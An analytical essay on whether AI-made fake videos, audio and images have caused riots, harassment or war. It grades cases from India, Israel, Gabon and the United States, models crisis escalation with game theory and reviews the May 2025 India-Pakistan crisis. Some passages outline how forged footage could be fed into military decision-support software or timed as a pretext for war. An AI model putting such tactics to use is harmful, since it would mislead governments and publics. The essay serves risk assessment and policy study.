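In April 2025, an AI-made video titled "Next Year in Jerusalem" spread among Israeli extremists online. It showed the al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem being destroyed and a Jewish temple rising in its place. The Palestinian foreign ministry condemned it as incitement. A believable report of an attack on al-Aqsa would be especially dangerous, but no outbreak of violence has been traced to the video.

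The most likely reason no riot followed within a few weeks is that the video presented the mosque's destruction as a wish, not as something that had already happened, and anyone in Jerusalem could see that the mosque was still standing. The pictures that circulated before the 1929 riots also seemed to express a wish, and they became part of the case for violence only after about a year of political campaigning. The lack of an early riot is therefore weak evidence about the video's longer-term effects. The war in Gaza also makes any small effect impossible to isolate.

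Political parties also make such material. The Assam video drew more than 4.6 million views before it was taken down after a notice from India's Supreme Court. Chowdhury lists several others from the BJP's branches in Assam and Delhi. One shows an opposition leader, Gaurav Gogoi, at the head of a procession of people in skullcaps and burqas, and another compares Muslims to mosquitoes that must be removed from the electoral roll.

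None of these videos is a fabricated flashpoint, because a viewer who knows a video is invented has no specific event to avenge. Sam Gregory, who directs the human rights organisation WITNESS, nevertheless told Chowdhury that such videos could create a "permission structure" for violence. This is plausible, and it fits Horowitz's claim that killers need to feel justified. But nobody has measured whether towns where people watched more of these videos later had more attacks. Researchers might try an approach like that of the study of anti-refugee posts in Germany, if platforms let them see who watched which videos.

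Gregory also said that people often share divisive AI content because it helps their side, not because it has fooled them. If so, labeling the content would do little to stop a party's supporters from spreading it.

### Fakes that led to no known violence

The synthetic ricin video of November 2025 had nearly all the features that should make a fabrication dangerous: it looked real, appeared within hours of the Delhi explosion, and repeated the familiar rumour of a plot to poison people. A Facebook page supporting Prime Minister Narendra Modi posted a similar video, then another showing the plotters poisoning food offerings at Hindu temples. Chowdhury reports no violence traced to any of these videos.

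One possible explanation is that the videos gave a mob no specific target. They blamed Muslim doctors in an unnamed laboratory, and the police had already arrested the real suspects in the ricin case. The kidnapping messages of 2018 were just as vague about the criminals, but villagers could more easily suspect any stranger of kidnapping than of running a laboratory. This is a guess from two kinds of rumour, and a ricin video that named a particular pharmacy might have drawn a mob.

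Other Indian fakes seem to have passed without trouble as well. In March 2025 a video showed Modi in a skullcap performing Muslim prayers. Chowdhury (2025), in *Video Of Modi Wearing Skull Cap and Offering Namaz Is A Deepfake*, found that AI had produced both the pictures and the sound. NewsMeter's *‘Babri Masjid’ in West Bengal* examined an image of two opposition leaders at the site of a controversial new mosque. The image showed a nearly finished building, but only a foundation stone had been laid.

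Fact-checks are a weak source on what happened next, because journalists publish them while a fake is still spreading and rarely follow up. Fact-checkers might never hear about a scuffle in one village, though they would usually hear about a riot.

The clearest evidence of harm comes from cases with no crowd. In January 2024 a recording spread of what seemed to be the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore in the United States, insulting Black students and Jewish parents. The school district put him on leave, strangers threatened him and police watched his house. Forensic analysts found signs of AI in the recording, and investigators traced it to the school's athletic director. In 2025 the director accepted a conviction for disrupting the school and a four-month jail sentence, without admitting guilt. Without the recording, nobody would have threatened the principal over those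 remarks, because he never made them.

In January 2026, an immigration officer shot and killed a woman, Renee Good, in Minneapolis. The officer wore a mask, so people asked AI tools to remove it from the footage, but the tools could only invent a face. Users then attached a name to the invented face, and at least two men with that name received abuse, although neither had anything to do with the shooting. The people who made the images may have believed they were helping to identify a killer.

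In Gabon, the suspicion that a video was fake may have been enough to cause unrest. President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for weeks after a stroke when his government released a New Year's video for 2019 in which he looked stiff and strange. Opponents suggested that it was a deepfake. A week later, a group of soldiers briefly seized the state radio station, and their leader cited the address as a reason to doubt that Bongo could govern. Later forensic tests found no sign of manipulation. But Bongo was ill, so the soldiers had grounds for doubt even if they thought the video was genuine.

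### The grades

| Case | Was the item AI-made? | Did participants see or hear it first? | Did it change what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ujjain, 2026 | Only the police say so | Unknown | Possibly, alongside a real demolition and ordinary videos |
| Indonesia, 2025 | Probably, at least in part | Probably some of them | Perhaps the choice of one house, but not the riots |
| London, 2023 | Almost certainly | Probably some of them | Little, if at all |
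| Gabon, 2019 | Probably not | Yes | Possibly, by adding to existing doubts |
| Pikesville, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it led to threats, not violence |
| Minneapolis, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it led to abuse, not violence |
| Al-Aqsa video, 2025 | Yes | No violence traced to it | No known effect |
| Ricin videos, 2025 | Yes | No violence traced to them | No known effect |

No case involving a riot gets a clear yes in all three columns, partly because riots are hard to study. In Pikesville, investigators had one recording, one victim and a short list of people with a motive. In Jakarta, thousands of people were on the streets, each with several reasons to be there, and most did not want to explain themselves to the police.

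The grades also depend on who investigates. A local fake in a language that few fact-checkers read could have helped start a riot without anyone noticing the footage was synthetic. The opposite error is just as possible, since officials can now blame AI for unrest that would have happened anyway.

Ujjain could still move up the table. The police have seized phones from people they arrested and are checking their call records and social media activity. Call records show who spoke to whom, which could expose organisers, but not what anyone watched. To find that out, investigators would need timed viewing histories from the phones or Instagram. If many of the stone-throwers were at home at eight o'clock, watched a synthetic video of the mosque collapsing and then set out, the police would have a strong case. If most answered the 2 am call or heard about the hammers from a neighbour, the AI clips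 would matter much less, even if the police have described them correctly.

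## How false footage could push states towards war

A government has better ways of checking a report than the crowds in Ujjain or Jakarta had. It can look at satellite pictures, question staff at its own border posts or phone the other government. But in a military crisis, the other side could attack while the government is still checking.

### The fear of being attacked first

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may think the other is about to shoot, if only out of fear of being shot, which gives each a reason to shoot first.

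States face the same problem under crisis instability. Suppose two states must each decide whether to hold or attack, and each receives these invented payoffs:

| | The other state holds | The other state attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | 4 | 0 |
| Attacks | 3 | 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both states, so neither wants a war for its own sake. If p is the chance that the other state will attack, holding is worth 4(1 − p) on average and attacking is worth 3(1 − p) + p. Holding is at least as good as attacking only if p is one half or less.

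Suppose the government across the border from the town with the shrine puts that chance at 0.4. Holding is worth 2.4 and attacking 2.2, so it holds. Then a fabricated video seems to show artillery moving up to the border, and the government raises its estimate to 0.6. Holding is now worth 1.6 and attacking 1.8, so it attacks, even though its goals haven't changed.

By Bayes' rule, the video can do this if the government thinks such footage is 2.25 times as likely to appear before an attack as at other times. The same video would move a government that initially put the probability of an attack at 0.1 only to 0.2. Footage is therefore most dangerous in a crisis that is already tense for other reasons.

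As with the caretaker's neighbours, privately knowing the truth is not enough. A rival government that knows the video is fake, but can see that its neighbour thinks it is real, still has reason to expect an attack and strike first.

The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs. If a state that held while the other attacked expected a payoff of 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because most of its missiles would survive, it would hold at any estimated chance of attack up to two-thirds. The artillery video would then raise its estimate without changing its decision.

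Schelling asked whether two rational players could gradually frighten each other into war. In the version of his analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), each player has a known chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake. With his payoffs, the threshold for attacking was also one half. Both players chose to hold when the chance was 20% for each, and both chose to attack when it was 80% for even one of them. There was no gradual spiral, because players who both know the odds can work out whether either has a reason to strike, and worrying about each other's worries gives them no further reason.

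He did find a spiral when people act from nervousness, and another when they rely on imperfect warning systems. Such a system can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or a plane for a seagull. A state that feels threatened will accept weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to react to a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and accepts weaker evidence too.

False footage adds to the false alarms that a government could mistake for an attack. A government can guard against them by demanding better evidence, but it will then be slower to recognise a real attack. Footage can also undermine Schelling's assumption that both sides know the odds, since one government may have watched a video that the other has never heard of.

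### A provocateur with a known motive

A provocation may still work after the person behind it is exposed. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström describe a game in which the provocation works even though everybody already knows what the provocateur wants.

The leaders of countries A and B each choose an aggressive or a peaceful action. Each leader knows how much they would lose by being aggressive, but not how much the other would. Leaders who would lose little are always aggressive, and those who would lose a lot never are. Moderates prefer to do whatever they expect the other leader to do. Before the leaders choose, a provocateur who knows how A's leader feels can send a public message. Both leaders know that the provocateur wants A to be aggressive and B to be peaceful. The provocateur loses nothing by sending the message, which contains no proof.

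The provocateur sends the message only when A's leader is a moderate who would otherwise keep the peace but could be frightened into aggression. With any other leader in A, the message would make B more hostile and gain the provocateur nothing. B's leader knows this, takes the message as a sign that A is about to become aggressive, and becomes aggressive as well, unless B is a country that never fights. A's leader can predict that response and so becomes aggressive too, even if neither leader believes what the message says.

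Invented numbers can illustrate the damage. Suppose a leader loses 6 by staying peaceful when the other leader is aggressive, and gains 2, minus the private cost, by being aggressive when the other is peaceful. The private cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Without a provocateur, each leader is aggressive one time in three, and both are peaceful 44% of the time. With a provocateur, a provocation occurs about 10% of the time, after which B's leader is aggressive 60% of the time. Overall, the chance that both leaders are peaceful falls to 36%.

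Part of that fall comes from times when the provocateur is silent. B's leader infers from the silence that A's leader is not one of the easily scared moderates, who would have kept the peace if left alone. B's leader is therefore aggressive 35% of the time after silence, slightly more often than if there were no provocateur. Baliga and Sjöström compare this to the Sherlock Holmes story in which the clue is a dog that did not bark.

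In this game, a video of a massacre would work no better than a speech, and debunking it would not calm anyone who had taken it as a clue to the other leader's intentions. But the result depends on the provocateur knowing something about A's leader. An anonymous forger in a third country probably doesn't, so B can infer much less from an anonymous clip. An ill-informed provocateur can also get the worst possible result when tensions are low, with B becoming aggressive while A stays peaceful.

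The game also has an outcome in which both leaders ignore every message. Two governments that have long ignored viral clips could continue to do so. The public's reaction matters because this outcome disappears if B's leader gains enough popularity by reacting toughly to a provocation.

### Four routes to a decision

Forged footage can influence a decision about war through the public, soldiers who receive orders, the people and software that assess a battle, or a government that wants an excuse. The times below are rough estimates.

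| Route | Who has to be fooled | Time to check | Checks in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public anger | Voters, or anyone else whose anger the leader fears | Usually days | Leaders who wait, or who offer a milder response |
| A forged order or statement | Soldiers, or the rival government | Minutes to hours | Codes, a second officer, a call to the supposed speaker |
| A false battlefield report | Commanders, analysts or their software | Minutes if missiles may be coming, otherwise hours | Radar, satellites, troops at the scene |
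| A pretext | The public and allies, but not the government that uses it | As long as the planners allow | Journalists, foreign intelligence agencies, allies who ask for proof |

### Public anger

People become much more willing to use force after reading about a single invented threat. Between 12 February and 11 March 2021, a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 4,144 Russians read fictional news and then said whether they would support military action against Georgia or Latvia. *Pre-war experimental evidence that Putin's propaganda elicited strong support for military invasion* (Krishnarajan and Tolstrup, 2023) reports how their answers changed with the news they had read.

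| What people read | Support for using force |
|---|---|
| The neighbour changed the colour of its passports | 8% |
| The neighbour restricted the teaching of Russian and called Russians "uncultured" | 13% |
| The neighbour prepared to deploy long-range missiles and called Russians weak | 40% |
| The missile story, with a statement from President Vladimir Putin calling it a direct threat | 48% |

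Among Putin's supporters, the last figure was 59%. It made no difference overall whether the neighbour was Georgia or Latvia, although Latvia belongs to NATO and attacking it could mean war with the United States.

The gap between 13% and 40% suggests that a forger who wants a foreign public to support a war would do better with footage of missiles than of insults. But restricting a language is much less severe than burning a shrine or killing people, and the experiment didn't test either of those.

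Deaths can also make people more willing to fight, depending on how they happen. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, gave an online sample of Americans several versions of a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. An attack on the Americans raised the share willing to use force from 40% to 64%. Respondents also preferred a tougher response when the planes collided by chance and the American pilot died than when the planes narrowly missed each other. The pilot's death in a storm on a routine patrol did not increase respondents' resolve.

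The result for the chance collision suggests that explaining that nobody meant any harm may not calm the public. A forger might need to show only a death during a confrontation, not a deliberate attack. The participants read short texts, which were enough to change many people's answers, but these experiments can't show how much video would add.

People risk nothing by supporting force in a survey, and even if 40% of the public supports it, leaders decide whether to invade. The Russian results are better evidence that a leader could win support for a war than that the public could force a reluctant leader into one. Leaders who have complained loudly in public are at greater risk of being forced. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment in China, and found that leaders who invoke foreign provocations,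 even exaggerated ones, face more disapproval if they then fail to act toughly. A president who denounces a fabricated massacre on television before anyone has checked the footage may therefore find it hard to back down.

The evidence on whether leaders can calm people is mixed. In the Russian experiment, a statement from Putin that the neighbour's actions were not a direct threat barely changed support for force, even among his supporters. *Can China Back Down?*, which used another survey experiment about a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan, found that Chinese leaders might defuse public anger by threatening economic sanctions, accepting United Nations mediation or appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country. The results may differ because sanctions and mediation give angry people something other than war to support, while Putin's statement only offered reassurance, but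 the countries and scenarios also differ in other ways.

In late 2022, researchers tested corrections of pro-Kremlin claims in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine. According to *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (2024), the corrections reduced belief in the claims overall but did not change which side people supported. By then the war was months old and people had many other reasons for their choice. A correction might achieve more in the first days of a crisis, when one event is the main reason for anger. Corrections did achieve more in India and Pakistan, where Badrinathan and colleagues asked people about mob attacks.

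### Forged orders and statements

In March 2022, a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to lay down their arms appeared briefly on a Ukrainian news site. Zelenskyy's office denied it immediately. Byman and colleagues note that the office had warned before the war that such a video might appear. A forged order like this can lose a battle by persuading troops to surrender, but starting a war would take one that gets someone to open fire.

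Forging an order to launch nuclear weapons would be very hard. A forger would have to get past codes and several people who expect the order to arrive through a particular channel. According to a 2025 paper from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the leaders of France, Russia and the United States can each decide on a nuclear strike alone, while China may require a group to agree. A forged voice is a more realistic threat to a militia, or to a border unit whose officers use ordinary phones and can't reach headquarters.

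Training soldiers to distrust such messages is also risky. Byman and colleagues warn that soldiers who have learned to treat their leaders' instructions as possible fakes may ignore real ones. In a crisis, they could ignore a real order to cease fire.

A forger could also try to deceive the rival government with a recording in which a president appears to approve an invasion. That government could call the president within minutes, and some governments have hotlines for this. But a president who was planning an invasion would also deny it. Baliga and Sjöström make a similar point about appeals for peace, which every leader has a reason to make, whatever they intend. A denial is more convincing if the president lets the other side check it, for example by inspecting the barracks.

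### False reports from the battlefield

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, fake footage of the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln sinking spread online, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Information Disorder and Irregular Warfare*. The US Navy could check directly whether the carrier was still afloat, but allies and enemies who couldn't observe it themselves would have had to ask, or wait for someone they trusted to confirm whether it had sunk.

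Commanders increasingly see such reports after software has processed them. SIPRI describes AI decision-support systems that combine data from sensors, databases and open sources to summarise a situation, predict what will happen or recommend a response. Open sources can include social media, so a forger may be able to get a false report into a military system without hacking anything.

Suppose one person uses three accounts to post fabricated clips of the same burning airbase, each showing it from a different angle. A collection program gathers the clips, and a language model writes that three sources report an attack on the base. A news site repeats the story, and the next summary cites four sources. The officer who reads it sees a single sentence that expresses no doubt, and has no way to tell that all four reports began with one person.

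The officer could ask for the original clips, but may not. SIPRI warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without examining it. Even people who fully understand how a system works may lack the time to check its conclusions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) also warns that a flood of AI-made disinformation could overload analysts and leave less time for nuclear decisions.

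SIPRI also argues that AI is better at piecing together data than at judging an enemy's intentions. In an experiment that illustrates this weakness, researchers wrote manifestos in which leaders falsely presented their aggression as self-defence, and showed them to groups of 252 and 312 people and, 2,162 times, to ChatGPT. According to Scimex's *When leaders frame aggression in conflicts as defence*, the false stories were readily believed and increased support for the leaders. Newer models may be harder to fool. SIPRI suggests cross-checking information from several sources and systems, but this would expose the airbase forgery only if at least one of them was independent of the forger.

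A false report about a battle is most likely to matter when a commander must decide at once and cannot easily check it. If the report concerns an airbase with planes due to take off in an hour, somebody will phone the base, but if the base belongs to an ally whose phones are down, the report may be all the commander has.

### Pretexts

Before Germany invaded Poland in 1939, SS officers in Polish uniforms seized a radio station and broadcast a message condemning Germany. Byman and colleagues give this as an example of a government staging an outrage to justify a war it had already chosen, which did not require deceiving its own leaders.

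AI adds less here than on the other routes, because governments have always had the people and money to stage an incident. The main advantage of using AI may be secrecy. The 1939 radio station operation needed men, uniforms and a building, and any of the men could have talked. Two people with a video generator could now fabricate a similar attack, though staff at the station could still say that it never happened.

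Exposing the forgery is unlikely to change such a government's mind, but it can make the war harder to fight. An ally that joined to avenge an attack may leave on learning that the attack never happened. Soldiers and voters may also become less enthusiastic, especially if the exposure comes before the fighting has given them other reasons to hate the enemy. The planners can reduce this risk by starting the war within hours of releasing the footage, before anyone can finish checking it.

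### Why war may still be unlikely

Sceptics can point to the Abraham Lincoln as a typical case, because a government can usually find out for itself whether something big has happened. A forger can make a video of a missile launch but can't easily fake the matching radar track. People near an event also have ways to learn the truth, and *Seeing is disbelieving* argues that whether people in war zones believe false claims depends partly on how close they are to the events.

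Leaders can also ignore an angry public, distract it or wait until it loses interest. An authoritarian government can suppress the footage or arrest the protesters, and an elected one can announce an inquiry.

The historical record also supports the sceptics. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three wars between states since 1816 that began mainly because one side feared an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Reiter argues that leaders usually wait because striking first has political disadvantages, such as being blamed for the war. The payoff for attacking a state that would have held may therefore be much lower than the 3 used in the worked game.

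The rarity of such wars is less reassuring if governments only narrowly avoided others. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that the risk of war between the great powers was high throughout the Cold War, and that they avoided it, sometimes narrowly, by managing that risk. They credit direct communication, a shared understanding of nuclear red lines and leaders having hours to decide. The absence of such a war doesn't show whether they are right. If the chance of one had been 2% every year, there would still have been a 40% chance of getting through 45 years without one.

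Kempkey and colleagues think AI could weaken those protections by giving governments less time to decide and making them doubt what they see and hear in a crisis. They also accept that AI could help governments manage crises. They estimate the direction of the risk but not its size.

The claim that few wars begin by accident also doesn't cover much of the danger, because false footage could lead a government to start a war deliberately. SIPRI uses "accidental" for escalation that results from mistaken or unauthorised actions. A president who watches a fabricated massacre, consults the cabinet and orders an attack has made an authorised decision based on false information. A historian might reasonably call the resulting war deliberate, though the president would not have chosen it without the forgery.

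The sceptics' confidence in sensors is least justified when the question is who did something or why. A satellite can show that a village burned, but usually not whether soldiers, rebels or a cooking fire burned it. Radar cannot confirm what a general said in a private meeting. The other government's best sensors have nothing to detect when a forger invents a motive or culprit for a real event instead of faking missiles or ships.

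Neighbouring states have the least time to assess a warning of attack. SIPRI notes this problem for India and Pakistan, whose missiles would have only a short distance to travel. Countries with small nuclear forces also have more reason to fear losing them to a first strike. Russia and the United States are farther apart but keep some weapons ready to launch within minutes. India normally stores its warheads separately from its missiles, which gives its leaders more time before they could use them. Conventional weapons need no such preparation, so a false report in a crisis between neighbours is more likely to lead to shelling or an air strike first.

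A government with poor surveillance can be almost as badly informed as a crowd. Suppose the country across the border from the town has no satellites, one working drone and a single consulate in the region. At two in the morning, its government receives a clip of soldiers shooting members of the minority beside the shrine. Fog has grounded the drone, and nobody at the consulate answers the phone.

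## False reports in crises between states

In May 2025 India and Pakistan attacked each other for four days, while false footage of the fighting reached millions of people. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and by then almost anyone could clone a general's voice, so the crisis is the best test so far of whether such footage can push states into a larger war. Nobody has shown that a false report changed a military decision on either side, but both governments have kept most of their records secret, so evidence could still emerge.

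### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a tourist town in Indian-administered Kashmir. A militant group called the Resistance Front claimed the attack and later retracted the claim. India accused Pakistan of being behind the attack. Pakistan denied this and said that India had staged the killings as an excuse to use force. Pakistan has published no convincing evidence for that accusation. If it were true, the attack would itself be a fabricated flashpoint, because real killings would have been falsely blamed on Pakistan.

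*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 experts, former diplomats and former military officers from the two countries. From India's perspective the crisis began with the killings, and from Pakistan's it began with India's first missile strike. Pakistan had offered to join an investigation, but some former Indian officials said their experience after the 2008 Mumbai attacks had taught them to distrust such offers. So the two governments never agreed on who was responsible for the killings, and even genuine footage of the gunmen would not have shown who sent them.

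The table sets the main false or disputed items beside what the two governments did. Times are Indian.

| Date | What governments and armed forces did | False or disputed items |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 April | India suspends a treaty on shared rivers and expels diplomats; Pakistan closes its airspace to Indian aircraft | |
| 25 April to 6 May | Troops exchange fire across the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir | An altered video in which Donald Trump threatens to "erase Pakistan" if it attacks India |
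| 7 May, from 1.05 am | India strikes nine sites that it calls terrorist camps | Old photographs of crashed jets; claims of a coup in Pakistan |
| 8 May | India strikes Pakistani air defences and reports drone and missile attacks, which Pakistan denies making | A deepfake of Pakistan's military spokesman; claims that India has destroyed Karachi's port |
| 9 May | The US vice-president, JD Vance, urges India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to talk to Pakistan | The port's own account reports heavy damage; the port blames hackers |
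| 10 May, before dawn | India strikes 11 air bases and Pakistan attacks Indian bases | |
| 10 May, about 8 am | American diplomats press both sides to stop | Reports that Pakistan's nuclear command body will meet |
| 10 May, 5 pm | A ceasefire takes effect after the two armies speak by hotline | |
| 12 May, about midnight | | Claims of a radiation leak in Pakistan |

About 70 people died in the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025), and neither country had fired missiles so deep into the other's territory since both became nuclear powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) counts the conflict as their sixth militarised crisis since they tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

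Most of the false items appeared after India's first strikes, so they can't have started the fighting. The Trump video came earlier, but Indian officials could ask Washington directly whether it would back them.

### False victories

Recycled footage was the most common type of falsehood on both sides. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025), a report for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank, describes how Indian news outlets presented footage of Israeli air strikes on Gaza as Indian strikes on Pakistan. Pakistani users passed off old footage of an oil tanker explosion in Dubai as a strike on Indian military bases. People on both sides also posted clips from military video games, with patriotic music and captions.

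Indian television channels including Zee News and News18 India falsely reported a coup in Pakistan, the arrest of its army chief, Asim Munir, and the capture of Islamabad by Indian forces. Several outlets used a picture of a 2023 naval exercise in posts about an attack on Karachi that never happened, and an Indian cabinet minister, Kiren Rijiju, shared one of the posts. Pakistani outlets such as Samaa TV and Dunya News also published unverified stories, often with old footage.

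The best-known deepfake used altered footage from 2024 to show Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's spokesman, admitting that Pakistan had lost two JF-17 fighter jets. It appeared on 8 May, while Chaudhry was giving real updates on the fighting, and an Indian journalist and a television channel were among those who shared it. In Pakistan, the most persistent AI campaign claimed that Pakistan had captured an Indian pilot, Shivangi Singh. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict in the Age of Algorithms*, a study by Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, found that many of the AI-made images of captured Indian women were sexual.

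Nearly all of these items were claims of victory, and only a few resembled the burning shrine in the border town. Pakistani accounts blamed an Indian drone for an unrelated fire at the Faisal Mosque in Islamabad, and Indian channels reported a suicide bombing in Rajouri, in Indian-administered Kashmir, that the authorities never confirmed. Several channels also called Qari Mohammad Iqbal, who was killed in Poonch, a Pakistani terrorist. He was a local seminary teacher who had died in Pakistani shelling, as the police quickly made clear.

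Some people spread falsehoods openly and on purpose. The Jaipur Dialogues, a Hindu nationalist account on X, told its more than 460,000 followers to share any news that harmed Pakistan, "true or false", and to bury any that harmed India. It said it wanted to spread panic across the border.

AI may not have increased the total amount of false material much. Pratik Sinha, a co-founder of the Indian fact-checking group Alt News, told Article 14 that the volume was comparable to that of 2019, when India and Pakistan had last fought after an attack in Kashmir. Nobody could generate a video of a general from a text prompt in 2019. Sinha's comparison is an impression based on what his group had time to examine, but it fits the argument that demand for false stories matters more than supply.

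### How far the falsehoods travelled

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group in London, tracked individual claims on X. X lets users write corrections called Community Notes, which appear beneath a post if enough other users rate them helpful. The figures in the table come from ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025), except for the stadium picture entry, which comes from Khan, Raj and Khan.

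| What the post claimed to show | What it was | Views | Community Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawalpindi's cricket stadium in ruins | AI-made image | 9.6 million | None |
| Karachi's port after an Indian attack | A plane crash in Philadelphia | 2.9 million | Within 40 minutes |
| Pakistan's promised reply to India, posted by its government | A montage that included a video game | 2.4 million | After more than 20 hours |
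| "Entire port" of Karachi "in ashes" | A false statement | 2 million | None |
| Pakistan's spokesman admitting losses | Deepfake | 824,800 | None |
| Trump threatening Pakistan | Deepfake | 793,300 | Within 24 hours |
| A newly downed Indian Rafale jet | A different type of jet that crashed in 2024 | 611,300 | Within 10 minutes, but later gone |

The table includes these posts because they were popular, so they are not typical. View counts also don't measure belief, and one person can account for several views. Still, the stadium picture got more than three times as many views as any recycled clip in the table. It exaggerated a real event, as a drone had come down beside the stadium on 8 May.

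The notes never appeared on the two spokesman posts, while copies of the Trump video also got a label saying it had been manipulated. ISD suggests that Chaudhry's lower profile made the deepfake harder for users and detection software to judge. But a local general is the kind of person a forger would want to imitate in a regional crisis.

Khan, Raj and Khan examined 437 misleading posts on X. Accounts with a blue verification tick had published 179 of them. Only 73 of the 437, or one in six, carried a Community Note. The researchers had searched for claims that fact-checkers had already identified, so less familiar falsehoods may have attracted even fewer notes. Counting posts on X also excludes other platforms. Khan, Khan and colleagues often found more harmful content on TikTok, and they could not see private WhatsApp messages.

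The view counts probably understate television's effect. ISD identified at least ten Indian news channels that reported an attack on Karachi's port based on social media claims. Viewers who would have ignored an anonymous account then heard the same story from a newsreader. The next day, the port's own account announced heavy damage, so even people who looked for an official source would have found one that seemed to confirm the attack.

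Either government could easily check the port. Outsiders had more trouble checking how many Indian jets Pakistan had shot down, because India didn't confirm any losses until almost a month after the fighting began. The picture of the downed Rafale was false, but anyone who also dismissed the claim of Indian losses would have been wrong.

### Looking for an effect on decisions

India's chief of defence staff, General Anil Chauhan, said that 15% of the time during the operation was spent countering fake news, according to a newspaper report cited by Wan (2026) in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*. Taken literally, that would be about 14 hours out of four days, although it isn't clear whose time Chauhan meant or how anyone measured it. The figure suggests that false stories tired and distracted the armed forces, which could matter in a longer war. It doesn't suggest that the stories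 fooled them, because officers denying a pilot's capture, for example, would know where she was.

If a fake had changed a decision, one of the military steps might be hard to explain by real events alone. India's strikes on 7 May followed the killing of 26 people, and India had also used force after attacks in 2016 and 2019. Around midnight on 9 May, Indian air defences intercepted what they took to be a Pakistani ballistic missile near Sirsa, in northern India. Less than two hours later India hit the air bases, and Pakistan launched its own operation against Indian bases. Each step has a plausible cause that involves no fabricated footage.

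McClafferty concludes that the escalation was mainly deliberate, meaning that each government knowingly chose to cross a line. But a leader who has been deceived can also escalate deliberately, and McClafferty interviewed experts and former officials, who may not know what information the leaders had that night.

Of these items, the spokesman deepfake seems most likely to have interested a military planner, since enemy losses are hard to count from a distance. But Pakistan has well over a hundred JF-17s, so an Indian commander who believed it had lost two would have had little reason to change the next morning's plan.

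A report about nuclear weapons is a better candidate, though it involved no footage. At about 8 am on 10 May, Reuters and other outlets reported, citing Pakistan's military, that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear arsenal. The defence minister, Khawaja Asif, denied this within a few hours. Akhtar (2026), in *Stability under Pressure*, an account of the crisis from a Pakistani viewpoint, also says that no meeting took place.

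The report may have made American diplomats more anxious to stop the fighting, though they were already anxious enough that Vance had phoned Modi the evening before to warn of a dramatic escalation. If the report had any effect, it probably helped bring about the ceasefire. It may also have been a deliberate warning that Pakistan later found it convenient to withdraw, in which case it was a threat rather than a false report.

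False stories could also have influenced the leaders through the public. Khan, Raj and Khan write that disinformation pushed decision-makers into more rigid positions, but they studied posts, which can't show what a prime minister felt obliged to do. The stories could have either raised or lowered public pressure to keep fighting. McClafferty writes that face-saving narratives, which let each side say it had done well enough to stop, helped to end the crisis. People who think their navy has burned the enemy's main port have less reason to demand revenge, but people who think their army is in Islamabad have no reason to want a ceasefire. When India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced the ceasefire, Indian nationalists abused him and his family online until he locked his X account. It is not known how many of them had believed the television reports.

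At least one fake appears to have reached the top of a government. An AI-made newspaper page showed Britain's Daily Telegraph praising Pakistan's air force, and days after the ceasefire Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, quoted it in the Senate as genuine. No decision depended on it, but a minister who accepts a flattering forgery might also accept one about an enemy's plans.

### SIPRI's two assessments

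Researchers at SIPRI have described the danger of that week in different terms. In June 2025 Matt Korda said that strikes on nuclear-related sites, combined with disinformation from third parties, had risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis, according to ThePrint's *Strikes on nuclear infra, disinfo nearly sparked nuclear crisis* (2025). In January 2026 Wan wrote that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly with a direct nuclear confrontation.

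SIPRI's yearbook, published that June, gives a less alarming account. In its chapter *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) say that India struck air and missile bases believed to have nuclear missions, but that both sides took "deliberate steps" to keep the conflict conventional. They still consider rapid, unexpected escalation a serious concern for the future. Their passage on the fighting doesn't mention disinformation.

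Both assessments can be right, because governments sometimes avoid a real danger by being careful. But "easily" is a strong word for Wan's evidence, which is that mainstream media on both sides broadcast false stories and that India's armed forces spent effort answering them. Neither point shows how a false story would have led to an order to attack.

Around midnight on 12 May, two days after the ceasefire, several large Indian accounts posted almost identical claims that radiation was leaking in Pakistan. They used hospital photographs from the Covid-19 pandemic, and one account added a forged government letter. Wan's case would have been stronger if they had posted on the morning of 10 May, a few hours after India had struck bases with suspected nuclear roles. Pakistan could have measured the radiation at its own sites and found no leak, but its commanders might still have wondered whether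 India was preparing its public for an attack on its nuclear arsenal. As in Baliga and Sjöström's game, the message could have done harm without anyone believing it. The accounts were well known for supporting India's government, so Pakistan might have read more into their posts than into an anonymous clip.

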